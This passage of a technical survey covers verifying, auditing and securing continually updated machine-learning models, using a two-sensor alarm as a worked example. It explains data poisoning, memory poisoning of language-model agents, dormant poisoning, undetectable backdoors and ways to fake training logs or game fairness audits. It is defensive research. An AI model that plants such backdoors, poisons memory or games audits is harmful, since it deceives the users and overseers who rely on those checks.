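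Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it can take less. They concluded that making proof-of-learning provably robust would require a better understanding of optimization in deep learning.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a successful replay shows that the next version is plausible, not that it arose in the way the log describes. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how an owner can swap training examples for others while keeping the updates almost identical. For the alarm, the updates can be exactly identical. A batch with a missed incident at (0.2, 0.8) and a false alarm at (0.6, 0.4) also turns version A into version B, so a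 replay can't show which batch the owner used. If the owner had no permission to use the original batch, the log could list this one instead.

One remedy is to make the model's owner fix the details before training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) requires the owner to commit to the random seed in advance. It also helps show whether a given example was used in training, by using the fact that models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen. In experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature, but new attacks might evade them.

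### Proofs that hide the model and the data

A replay requires the owner to hand over weights and data, which may be trade secrets or personal information. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. It relies on *commitments*, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe as short fingerprints that lock large pieces of data. The owner can't change the data after committing to it, but can later prove facts about it. For one update, the proof works roughly like this:

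1. The trainer commits to the current version, the new data and the next version.
2. The trainer writes the update as a set of equations. In tenths, the equation for the alarm's first weight is 12 = 20 + 2 × (3 − 7).
3. The trainer commits to the intermediate values in the calculation.
4. The verifier issues random challenges, which a trainer whose hidden numbers broke an equation would almost certainly fail.

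Checking the proof takes much less work than repeating the calculation. Large networks consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which are sums of many products. A method called sumcheck can verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20. Functions that don't reduce to simple arithmetic, such as exponentials, need a separate check against a table of valid inputs and outputs.

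*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which suits a model that keeps learning because the number of training steps need not be fixed in advance. After each step, the trainer publishes a commitment to the new model and a proof that covers the entire training so far. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, regardless of the number of steps. Most of the computation goes into producing it. The table compares Kaizen with *zkDL* (2023), *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and VeriLoRA, a system that Xia and colleagues review. The last two prove fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to a fixed model. The systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable.

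| System | Model | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes |
| *zkDL* | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model with a small add-on | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters, with a small add-on | 2 to 4 minutes |

Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it. A system that took a hundred such steps each night would need between three and seven hours to prove them, which might be acceptable, but one that learned continuously would fall further and further behind. Xia and colleagues also describe alternatives that need less computation. Trusted hardware is fast but requires trusting the chip's maker, and having several providers repeat the computation works only if at least one of them is honest.

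A model can be bad even if the proof of its training is correct. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that a trainer who chooses the random seed can bias the result while following the training procedure exactly. The owner of the alarm could try seeds until one shuffled the data into the one order in six that leaves the alarm permanently silent, and then prove that every update was correct. Committing to the seed before the data arrive would prevent this. Tan and colleagues' method instead proves that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one for the data. The proof then doesn't depend on the seed, but the method works only for convex problems, which exclude deep networks.

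Another approach is to prove how well a version performs and ignore how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to a version, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the version's score on them. Because the texts are chosen after the commitment, the trainer cannot tune that version to them. Liang and colleagues estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates are sums of measurements of separate operations, not timings of a complete proof.

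The commitment takes longer than the proof, at a little over two minutes per billion parameters. The owner makes it once for a fixed model but must repeat it after every update that changes all the weights, which takes about half an hour for 13 billion parameters. The score is also only as informative as the tests. For example, the owner could prove that version B of the alarm scores perfectly on the two examples that produced it.

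*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit as combining the two kinds of proof. The provider first proves that the committed data and training produced the committed model, and auditors can then request further evaluations.

### Auditing a model that is about to change

Many audits use no cryptography. An auditor sends inputs to a model, looks at the outputs and estimates some property. The usual example is statistical parity, the gap between two groups in how often the model gives a positive answer:

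μ(f) = |P(f(x) = 1 | group 0) − P(f(x) = 1 | group 1)|

The owner may change the model after the audit. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask for an estimate that survives this. They assume that the auditor knows the class H of models the owner can choose from, such as all linear classifiers. An audit with queries S and estimate μ̂ is *manipulation-proof* with tolerance ε if

|μ(h) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model h in H that gives the same answers on S.

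If the owner then switches to another model in H that agrees with the recorded answers, the gap stays close to the estimate.

An accurate audit may fail this test. In Yan and Zhang's example, every model rejects everyone in one group, while any pattern of answers is possible in the other. The auditor queries a random half of the second group and accurately estimates the gap in acceptance rates between the groups. The owner can then keep those answers and change the rest, moving the gap by up to 0.5.

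Carefully chosen queries can prevent this. Yan and Zhang's best deterministic method picks each query to narrow down the remaining models as fast as possible in the worst case, and stops when those models' gaps are all within 2ε of one another. It uses the fewest queries possible but takes too much computation, so they also give a practical randomised method that needs only slightly more queries.

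For version A of the alarm, a simpler search is enough. The auditor sets x₂ to 0 and repeatedly halves the range of x₁ to find where the alarm starts to sound, then does the same with x₂ at 1. Ten queries locate each point to within 0.001, and the two points determine the line between inputs that trigger the alarm and inputs that don't. Random sampling would need on the order of 10,000 queries to estimate a gap to within 0.01.

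The search works so well that it leaves almost no room for updates, because any linear alarm that gives the same 20 answers is nearly identical to version A. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) make this objection to manipulation-proofness in general. They note that a full audit can take months, and that a business may have good reason to replace its model during that time, perhaps with a different kind.

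In their version of the problem, the auditor knows nothing about the original model's class. The owner supplies a random sample of cases with the model's answers and names a class F from which the next model will come. The auditor estimates the gap and looks for models in F that preserve it. The permitted updates, which Ajarra and Basu call the *prospect class*, are

{f in F : |μ(f) − μ(f\*)| ≤ ε},

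where f\* is the model in F whose gap is closest to the original's. A *weak* audit has to find one such model, and a *strong* audit has to find all of them.

An update can therefore change any number of individual answers as long as the gap stays the same. Suppose a company uses the alarm in two buildings, where the readings are always (0.7, 0.3) in the north building and (0.3, 0.7) in the south. Version A always sounds in the north and never in the south, and version B does the opposite. The gap is 1 for both, so updating from A to B preserves statistical parity even though it reverses every answer. The follow-up paper, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), keeps the sign of the gap so that an audit shows which group the model favours.

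**How much data an audit needs.** For a finite class F of candidate models, Ajarra and Basu give a sufficient sample size for a weak audit that grows like (18/ε²) · log(8|F|/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 candidate models and both ε and δ at 0.05, this is roughly 86,000 cases. The cases are drawn at random rather than chosen by the auditor, and each comes with the model's answer.

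For infinite classes, they replace the number of models with a measure of complexity. The standard measure in learning theory, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Their SP dimension counts labellings as different only if they produce different gaps between the groups. Two readings from the north building and one from the south can be labelled in eight ways, but these produce only five different gaps, counting opposite directions separately. For straight-line classifiers, the SP dimension is therefore log₂ 5, or about 2.3, compared with a VC dimension of 3.

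Auditing can be easier than learning in the sense that the auditor doesn't have to distinguish between models that treat the groups alike. In practice, this saves little data. The required sample grows roughly like the SP dimension divided by ε², and Ajarra and Basu acknowledge that learning needs the same amount of data up to constant factors. For finite classes, they even find that a weak audit needs more. If the class has infinite VC dimension, neither kind of audit is possible.

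The paper also wrongly claims that a largest set of points that the class can label in every way always includes both groups. In Yan and Zhang's example, every model rejects the whole of one group, so such a set can't include any points from that group. The proof of the minimum sample size relies on the paper's claim, so the proof doesn't cover classes like this one.

In experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with a small neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 on data about reoffending and 0.008 on data about students. Both errors are larger than the experiments' tolerance of 0.005, so an audit of this size can't reliably show whether an update stays within that tolerance.

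When a model changes repeatedly, the auditor should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one, because small permitted changes can add up. Drift can still widen the gap without any update. Other properties may be even harder to audit, and *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) lists manipulation-proof audits of privacy and data minimization as open problems.

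### Does disclosure help attackers?

The usual objection to transparency is that attackers can use the same information, and this is a real concern for the alarm. Anyone with the auditor's access could make the same 20 queries and get a working copy of version A. A thief could then use the copy to find readings that keep the alarm silent. Ajarra and Basu also warn that audits that reconstruct the model expose its owner to copying.

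One reply is that secrecy offers little protection if attackers can query the system, since they could work out the alarm's hidden weights in only 20 attempts. This reply is weaker when attempts are limited or risky, as they would be for a burglar. The case for secrecy is also stronger when the model changes, because an attacker would have to repeat the queries after each update, while a public log would reveal the new weights immediately.

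A better solution is an audit that reveals less about the model. In Ajarra and Basu's follow-up, the auditor requests comparisons between members of different groups and learns only how the model's treatment of them differs. They prove that choosing a limited set of comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, and an attacker might still copy the model approximately. Their method can also work when the model's owner falsifies some answers to hide unfairness, if the chance of a false answer stays below one half.

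Zero-knowledge proofs let an auditor check claims about a model without seeing its weights. The owner can publish a commitment to every version, give regulators proofs about each one, and release the full log only to investigators after an accident. For a model as small as the alarm, the commitment has to include secret random digits, because otherwise anyone could try likely values for its three numbers until the fingerprint matched.

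## How is vulnerability defined when an attacker can supply the data it learns from?

An attacker who has copied version A of the alarm can search the copy for readings that keep it silent. For a fixed model, the usual measure of vulnerability is how much an input has to change before the output flips. The *robustness radius* of a model f at an input x is

r(x) = inf { maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

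In words, it is the smallest limit on the change to each reading that still lets an attacker flip the output, when the attacker may change every reading.

Both versions of the alarm sound at (0.9, 0.4). Lowering both readings by ε lowers the score by 3ε in each version, because the weights sum to 3. Version A's score there is 0.7, so its radius is 0.7/3 ≈ 0.233. Version B's score is 0.3, so its radius is 0.1. The update left the output unchanged but more than halved the tampering needed to silence the alarm. At (0.4, 0.9), the update raised the radius from 0.067 to 0.2. The radius therefore depends on both the version and the input.

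It also assumes that the attacker can change only the inputs to be classified, but an adaptive learner may also train on those inputs. Suppose one reading triggers version A, and an attacker gets that reading recorded as "quiet". The perceptron rule then treats it as a false alarm and makes the correction that leaves the alarm silent at every possible reading, a risk that the radius of 0.233 does not measure.

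### Harm within a budget

*Subcharacteristic definitions*, a list of quality terms on Booking.com's GitHub site, defines vulnerability as the ease with which someone can abuse a system for malicious purposes. To make "ease" precise for a learner, one has to specify what the attacker can do and what counts as harm. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, write T(D) for the set of all datasets into which the attacker could turn the clean data D, and J for the harm that the resulting model does. In this report's notation, the vulnerability of an update rule U at the current version θ is

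V = max J(U(θ, D̃)), over all D̃ in T(D).

The set T(D) is the attacker's budget. A *bounded* attacker changes up to n examples, altering each input and label by no more than a stated amount. An *unbounded* attacker adds or removes up to n examples of any kind. The harm J might be the overall error rate, the error on a few chosen inputs, or the success of a *backdoor*, which is a hidden trigger that changes the output whenever it appears in an input. The δ-safety of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues is the extreme case, in which the attacker may supply any data.

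A limit on the number of examples is often unrealistic, because an attacker can post more pages or open more accounts. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore measures the attacker's budget in time. The *earliness* of an attack is the time from its first tampered example to the end of data collection, and its *duration* is the time from the first tampered example to the last. Within limits on both, the attacker may tamper with any number of examples but can't backdate them.

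### Faster adaptation means faster corruption

A second small example shows why timing matters. Suppose a threshold starts at 0.5 and tracks readings between 0 and 1. If it is the mean of 99 readings, one false reading of 1 moves it to 50.5/100 = 0.505. If instead each new reading has a weight of 0.1, so that

θₜ₊₁ = 0.9θₜ + 0.1zₜ,

then one false reading moves it to 0.55 and five move it to 1 − 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.705. The mean would need 66 false readings to reach 0.7.

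The threshold moves just as fast when the readings are genuine. After a real jump to 1, the mean needs 66 readings to reach 0.7 and the weighted rule needs five. Owners who choose the weighted rule because it follows drift quickly also let an attacker move the threshold quickly. A drift detector receives the same readings whether the jump is real or an attacker supplied the data.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove a similar trade-off for a detector that flags anything farther than a distance r from the average of past data. The detector learns only from points it accepts, so the attacker's best strategy is to place each new point at the edge of the accepted region, on the side where the real attack lies. If the detector starts with n points and keeps every point, i attack points shift the average by at most r · ln(1 + i/n). If each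 new point replaces an old one, the shift is about r · i/n. With n = 100, a shift of 3r takes at least 1,909 attack points in the first case and about 300 in the second.

Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point closest to the new one, which one might expect to preserve more of the genuine data. In tests on real web traffic with 250 training points, an attacker could still get 20 kinds of attack accepted by overwriting at most 35% of the points.

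These results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν of it and the detector keeps accepting the genuine points, the expected shift never exceeds r · ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. For a share of 5%, the bound is about 0.053r. Limiting the attacker's share therefore protects the detector better than a long memory does, and still lets the detector adapt.

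Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, extend this kind of guarantee to any update rule of the form θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ). Each data point is tampered with probability ε. The attacker knows every parameter and all the data so far, and can choose each false value accordingly, whereas most earlier guarantees assume that the attacker fixes the false data before training starts. If ℓ(θ) is the harm done by parameters θ, the long-run average harm is at most the largest value, over all parameters θ and all false data points, of

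ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

where θ′ is the next version and λ is any function one likes. This works because the changes in λ add up to the difference between its last and first values, which becomes negligible when divided by a large number of steps.

For the threshold with weight 0.1, suppose genuine readings average 0.5 and the attacker supplies one reading in twenty. Let the harm be the upward shift, θ − 0.5, and choose λ(θ) = 10θ. An update changes 10θ by z − θ, so the expression reduces to E[z] − 0.5, which is at most 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The attacker therefore cannot keep the long-run average threshold above 0.525. This limit depends on the attacker's share of the readings but not on the weight, since λ(θ) = θ/w gives the same bound for any weight w. The weight does determine how far a burst of false readings can temporarily move the threshold.

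Finding a good λ is the hard part. Bose and colleagues find one for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, including a simple model that scores the helpfulness of a chatbot's answers. In their image experiments, which tampered with 1% to 5% of the data, the harm from every attack they tried stayed below the bound. They leave deep networks to future work.

Wang and Feizi propose a different defence against a burst, for systems that retrain at regular intervals. Each month the owners train a new model on recent data only, and the latest models vote on every answer. Suppose there are twelve models, each trained on one month of data, and an attack started within the last two months. The attacker can corrupt at most two votes. If seven of the ten older models vote "incident", any other answer can get at most five votes, so the result is safe no matter how many examples the attacker added.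 But when the correct answer changes, the vote will take about half a year to follow. An attacker who keeps going for that long can also change the result.

### How much malicious data any learner can tolerate

In 1985, Leslie Valiant proposed an early model of what is now called poisoning. Each training example is genuine with probability 1 − η, and otherwise an attacker chooses both the input and the label. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that, for all but trivial classes of rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε once η reaches ε/(1 + ε). For example, a learner can guarantee less than 5% error only if η is below about 4.8%.

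In the alarm example, suppose 5% of genuine readings are exactly (0.9, 0) and all of them are incidents. The attacker supplies 4.76% of the data and always submits (0.9, 0) with the label "quiet". The genuine incidents at that reading also make up 4.76% of the data, because they are 5% of the remaining 95.24%. The learner therefore sees both labels equally often at (0.9, 0) and can't tell which is genuine. If it picks "quiet", it will be wrong on 5% of genuine readings. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

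This theorem concerns the overall error rate. An attacker usually cares about particular inputs, such as the readings during one burglary, and may use the whole budget to target them.

### Predictions that state how much poisoning they withstand

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) defines a *robustly reliable* learner as one that outputs a label y and a level η for each input. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true rule belongs to a stated class and the attacker has tampered with at most a fraction η of the training data, even if all the tampering targeted that input.

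For two possible labels, the method works like this:

1. Among the rules that give the input the first label, find the one with the fewest errors on the training data.
2. Do the same for the second label.
3. Output the label whose best rule makes fewer errors. The prediction withstands one tampered example fewer than the number of errors made by the other label's best rule.
4. If the two are equal, abstain.

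Suppose an alarm with one sensor learns from 100 evenly spaced readings between 0 and 1, with 50 quiet readings below 0.5 and 50 incidents above it. It can learn any rule of the form "sound above some threshold". A rule that calls a new reading of 0.6 quiet has a threshold of at least 0.6, so it misclassifies at least ten of the training incidents. If at most nine examples are false, the true rule makes at most nine errors on the training data, so it must call 0.6 an incident, and that answer is certain. At 0.52, "incident" is certain only if at most one example is false.

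Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can do better. If two rules in the class disagree on a share 2η of the data, an attacker can relabel half of those examples and make both rules fit equally well. The learner can therefore be certain only where all such rules agree. Even so, when data is spread uniformly over a nine-dimensional ball, the boundary is flat and passes through the centre, and 1% of a large dataset is poisoned, the learner is certain on more than 80% of inputs.

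Earlier certificates guaranteed only that poisoning could not have changed the prediction. A model that always gives the same prediction meets that standard, even when it is wrong. Balcan and colleagues guarantee that the prediction is correct, which is more useful but requires the true rule to be in the class of rules the learner considers. Their guarantee also treats drift as a kind of attack, so training examples whose labels are out of date count against the poisoning budget just as false ones do.

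The definition is of little use for flexible models such as large neural networks. The learner has to abstain when two rules in its class fit all the training data but disagree about a new input, and a very flexible class nearly always contains such a pair. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) adds a measure of how complicated a rule is. For a given number of poisoned examples, its learner outputs a label and a level of complexity, and the label is correct if the true rule is simpler than that level.

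In the one-sensor example, if any rule is allowed, we can measure a rule's complexity by how many times its answer switches as the reading rises. The simplest rule that fits the data switches once. A rule that fits the data but calls 0.6 quiet has to switch three times. With no poisoning, "incident" is therefore correct at 0.6 if the true rule switches fewer than three times. The user has to judge whether that is plausible, because there is no mathematical way to settle it.

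Computation time is another obstacle, since the general method essentially retrains the classifier for every new input. Blum and Saless found much faster algorithms for some simple cases.

### Bounding every model that poisoned training could produce

Certified training makes no assumption about the true rule. It follows the update rule step by step and calculates a range that contains every parameter value an attacker could cause. Sosnin and colleagues' method, Abstract Gradient Training, does this for gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, in which each step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples:

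1. Start with a range of zero width around the initial parameters.
2. For each batch, bound the step that training could take, given any parameters in the current range and any tampering the budget allows.
3. Widen the range to include the results of all those steps.
4. After the last batch, bound the model's output over the whole range. If the answer to an input is the same throughout, no permitted attack could have changed it.

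The threshold with weight 0.1 is an example of gradient descent. Suppose every reading is 0.5 and the attacker can shift each one by up to 0.05.

| Updates | Range the attacker can really reach | Range the method calculates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.495 to 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.467 to 0.533 | 0.420 to 0.580 |
| 50 | 0.450 to 0.550 | −5.3 to 6.3 |

The calculated range is always correct, but after 50 updates it is too wide to be useful. The method loses precision in step 2, because it bounds each update separately from the threshold being updated. In actual training, a high threshold leads to a downward update, but the method also allows for an upward one. Bound propagation through a network loses precision for the same reason. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or less training than usual.

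One experiment resembles an update to a deployed system. A network first learned to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans without seeing the rarest disease. Its final part was then fine-tuned on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease. When the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could tamper with about 600 scans per batch, which is 20% of the new disease's scans. Beyond that point, the owners could no longer be sure that the update had improved anything. The guarantee was weaker against changes to the images themselves, and reached the same point at about 500 scans if each pixel could change by a little over 0.02.

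The vulnerability that fixed models also have limited the results too. When the attacker could also alter inputs after training, a change of 0.009 was enough to bring the guaranteed accuracy below 50%. The network was highly sensitive to changed inputs even without poisoning.

Partition aggregation, a simpler defence, splits the data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote, so one false example can corrupt only one vote. On handwritten digits with false labels, its guarantees matched or exceeded those of Abstract Gradient Training in every setting, but it used 3,000 models. Abstract Gradient Training works with an ordinary training procedure and typically takes less than twice as long as training alone. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the framework to privacy and to removing the influence of particular data.

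The method is sound but incomplete. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method for gradient-based training that is both sound and complete. It expresses the attack, all of training and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving this problem produces the worst possible attack and a proof that no other attack is worse. So far this is feasible only for small linear models. Both methods fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so a certificate covers only one training run, and an adaptive learner needs a new certificate for each update.

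### Attacks on systems that adapt while they answer

Test-time adaptation leaves little time for any such calculation, because the service updates itself on a batch of inputs and immediately answers that same batch. Anyone who contributes to the batch can influence other users' answers. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites experiments in which a few poisoned inputs substantially reduced accuracy. But Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that previous attacks relied on overly strong assumptions, such as access to other users' data, and found adaptation methods more robust than people had believed.

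More recent attacks succeed with less access. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, assume that the attacker knows the original public model but not the adaptation method or anyone else's inputs. On standard image benchmarks, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for about 90% of the inputs carrying the attacker's trigger, while its overall mix of answers looked normal. The attacker's inputs must land in the same batch as the victim's, but the service's owners would have trouble noticing the attack because they have no correct labels to compare the answers against.

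For a language-model agent with a persistent memory, the update rule is whatever decides which text to store, and the data may be any web page or message the agent reads. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that poisoning works across different memory designs, and that defences which screen text before storage are much weaker against attacks subtler than direct corruption. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that defences against malicious instructions in prompts cover memory only partly. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a defence substantially reduced how much malicious text reached memory but offered limited protection once the text was there. The practical risk is less clear, since *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the high success rates of one well-known attack came largely from idealised settings. Certified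 training does not help here, because storing text involves no gradient steps.

Poison can also stay inactive for several versions. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) tests defences against an attack whose harmful behaviour stays hidden until someone fine-tunes the model. Inspecting the poisoned version would reveal no harm, and the next update, on clean data, would bring it out. The harm J therefore has to cover later versions as well as the next one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises that continual learning requires a new security assessment for every version, which for some applications could mean several a day, according to UKAuthority. Dormant poison makes these assessments necessary, but they aren't enough because a poisoned version can pass its own. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards without an attacker,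 so a change for the worse doesn't prove there was an attack.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor in any model using a digital signature scheme. In such a scheme, only the holder of a secret key can produce signatures, but anyone can check them. The trainer adds a check for a valid signature in the fine details of each input, such as the last digits of the alarm's readings. If there is one, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only send inputs and look at outputs would have to forge a signature to notice a difference.

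An inspector who reads the model's code could find that check. The paper gives a stronger result for certain training methods based on random features, which are random transformations of the input. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but secretly tampers with the random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and the training data. Both results rest on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

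Undetectable backdoors also limit verification. Anyone with the secret can flip a backdoored model's answer by making a tiny change to the input, so the model has a tiny robustness radius. A fast and sound verifier that could prove the honest models robust would have to reject the backdoored ones. It would therefore distinguish the two, which no fast test can do.

The attacker in these results controls the training. An attacker who can only supply data is weaker, as *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves for backdoors that enter only through the labels of the training examples. If training on those examples installs the trigger rule in the model, a defender with full access and equally many labelled examples can reconstruct the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, so the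 attack fails. Kaneko's experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this pattern. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded with a simple secret key, and both stayed at chance with a cryptographically hard one.

The proof assumes the defender has a representative set of inputs with and without the trigger, which may be the hardest thing to get in practice. It also excludes attackers who design the training inputs around a secret, although outsiders can do this to many adaptive learners.

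Some remedies don't require finding the backdoor. One is to take the random numbers from a public source and require a zero-knowledge proof of training. This rules out tampering with the randomness or the weights, but an attacker can still supply false data.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proposes another defence, which removes the backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the correct score for a reading x is 2x₁ + x₂, and an untrusted model computes it correctly on most inputs. To get the score at x, the owners draw a random r from a much wider range, ask the model for the scores at x + r and at r, and subtract the second from the first, which cancels r. Each query on its own looks random, so a trigger hidden in x never reaches the model. Repeating this with new random values and taking the most common answer corrects for occasional errors. The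 correct answers, rather than the model, must have a known mathematical structure, such as being close to a linear or polynomial function. That is reasonable for a two-sensor alarm, but nobody knows of such a structure for recognising a pedestrian.

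## Can a proof about one version be reused for the next?

After an adaptive learner is updated, any existing proof is about the previous version. Verifying the new version from scratch is slow because it usually means proving many separate specifications. Singh (2022), in *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification*, gives a figure of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 for a safety-critical network, typically one for each of many test inputs. At ten seconds per proof, 10,000 proofs take about 28 hours on one machine, and 100,000 take more than eleven days. If a proof fails, the owners repair or retrain the network and then have to verify the new version.

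Engineers who verify ordinary software reuse the parts of the old proof that an edit doesn't affect. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is harder for a network because an update usually shifts weights in many layers, while a software edit usually changes a small part of a large program. Almost every intermediate number in the network then changes a little, so few steps of the old proof remain exactly true. General-purpose solvers can reuse what they have learned when someone adds or removes a constraint, but not when the numbers inside the constraints change. Ugare and colleagues also gave a commercial optimiser the old solution as a starting point, and gained almost nothing.

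One thing does help. Most updates leave the architecture alone, so the new version has the same units, connected in the same way.

### How far the alarm can move

Version A of the two-sensor alarm sounds when 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 ≥ 0, and the owners' rule requires an alarm whenever x₁ ≥ 0.8. Suppose an update changes each weight and the constant by at most ε. The worst case lowers all three by ε. If ε is below 1, the lowest score among the inputs the rule covers is still at (0.8, 0), where it falls from 0.1 to 0.1 − 1.8ε. The rule therefore holds as long as ε is at most 0.1/1.8, or about 0.056. The owners can reuse the proof after an update if none of the three numbers has changed by more than that.

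A quicker argument gives a smaller limit. No reading exceeds 1, so changing each of the three parameters by at most ε changes the score by at most 3ε. Version A's margin is 0.1, so the rule holds if ε is at most 0.033. This limit is correct but stricter than necessary, because it combines the largest possible change in the score, which occurs at (1, 1), with the smallest margin, which occurs at (0.8, 0). Suppose an update lowers every parameter by 0.05. The new alarm still scores 0.01 at (0.8, 0) and obeys the rule, but owners who relied on the quicker argument would have to reject the update or prove the rule again.

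Small updates add up, so the owners must measure ε from version A, the version with the proof. The update from A to B far exceeded both limits, and no method could have reused the proof for B, because B breaks the rule.

Reusing the proof saves no work for an alarm this simple, because a new check takes only one calculation at the worst corner. Reuse is useful for networks with hundreds or thousands of units.

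### Storing a box for every layer

Bound propagation gives a range for every unit, and the ranges for one layer together form a box. In the original proof, the permitted inputs lead into the first layer's box, each box leads into the next, and the last one lies within the safe outputs. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, store these boxes and recheck them after an update:

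1. Check that the new first layer sends every permitted input into the first stored box.
2. For each layer in between, check that it sends everything in the previous box into its own.
3. Check that the new last layer sends everything in the box before it to a safe output.

If every check succeeds, the new version meets the specification. Each check involves only one layer, so an exact solver can often handle it, and the checks can all run in parallel.

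The boxes are usually larger than necessary because bound propagation overestimates. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, a unit has a stored upper bound of 12. When the range of the two inputs grows from [−1, 1] to [−1, 1.1], interval arithmetic raises the bound to 12.4, which is outside the box. An exact calculation shows that the unit never exceeds 6.2, so the old proof still applies. Interval arithmetic gives a higher bound because it combines the maximums of two earlier units, even though the units reach those maximums at opposite inputs.

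When the inputs drift but the network stays the same, as in that example, Cheng and Yan also offer a test based on a *Lipschitz constant*, a number ℓ such that the output never changes by more than ℓ times the change in the input. If ℓ is 100 and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, each new output is within 2 of an old output. If the old outputs were between 1 and 8, the new ones must be between −1 and 10, which is acceptable if everything from −10 to 10 is safe. The constant depends on the network's weights, so this test doesn't cover updates to the network.

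If one layer's check fails, the owners can enlarge that layer's box and propagate it through the following layers until the result fits inside a stored box. If it never fits, they have to verify the whole network again.

Cheng and Yan tried the method on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a track by camera. They fine-tuned its network four times but kept the convolutional layers fixed, and verified only the layers after them because existing tools could not handle more. Rechecking took 4% to 38% of the original time after fine-tuning, and 0.2% to 5% after the range of inputs had widened. The fine-tuning figures include only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computation is smaller.

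### Leaving room for the weights to move

In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, Wei and Liu (2021) tested a network that predicts a person's movements from their recent velocities and, while in use, updates its weights at every step. Their verifier divides the inputs into 250 regions and bounds the output for each.

Dividing the inputs into regions takes most of the verification time, so Wei and Liu keep the old regions after an update and recalculate only the bounds. They also prove the specification for every network whose weights lie within small intervals around the current values, so an update that stays inside those intervals needs no new proof. If only the last layer learns, they can also keep the bounds for all the earlier layers. The table shows the average verification time per update.

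| What the verifier reuses | All layers learn | Only the last layer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6 s | 11.4 s |
| Regions | 3.9 s | 3.9 s |
| Regions and weight intervals | 0.43 s | 0.38 s |
| Regions, weight intervals and earlier layers | Not applicable | 0.12 s |

The roughly hundredfold speed-up that Wei and Liu report therefore applies only when the last layer alone learns, and it falls to about 27-fold when every layer learns.

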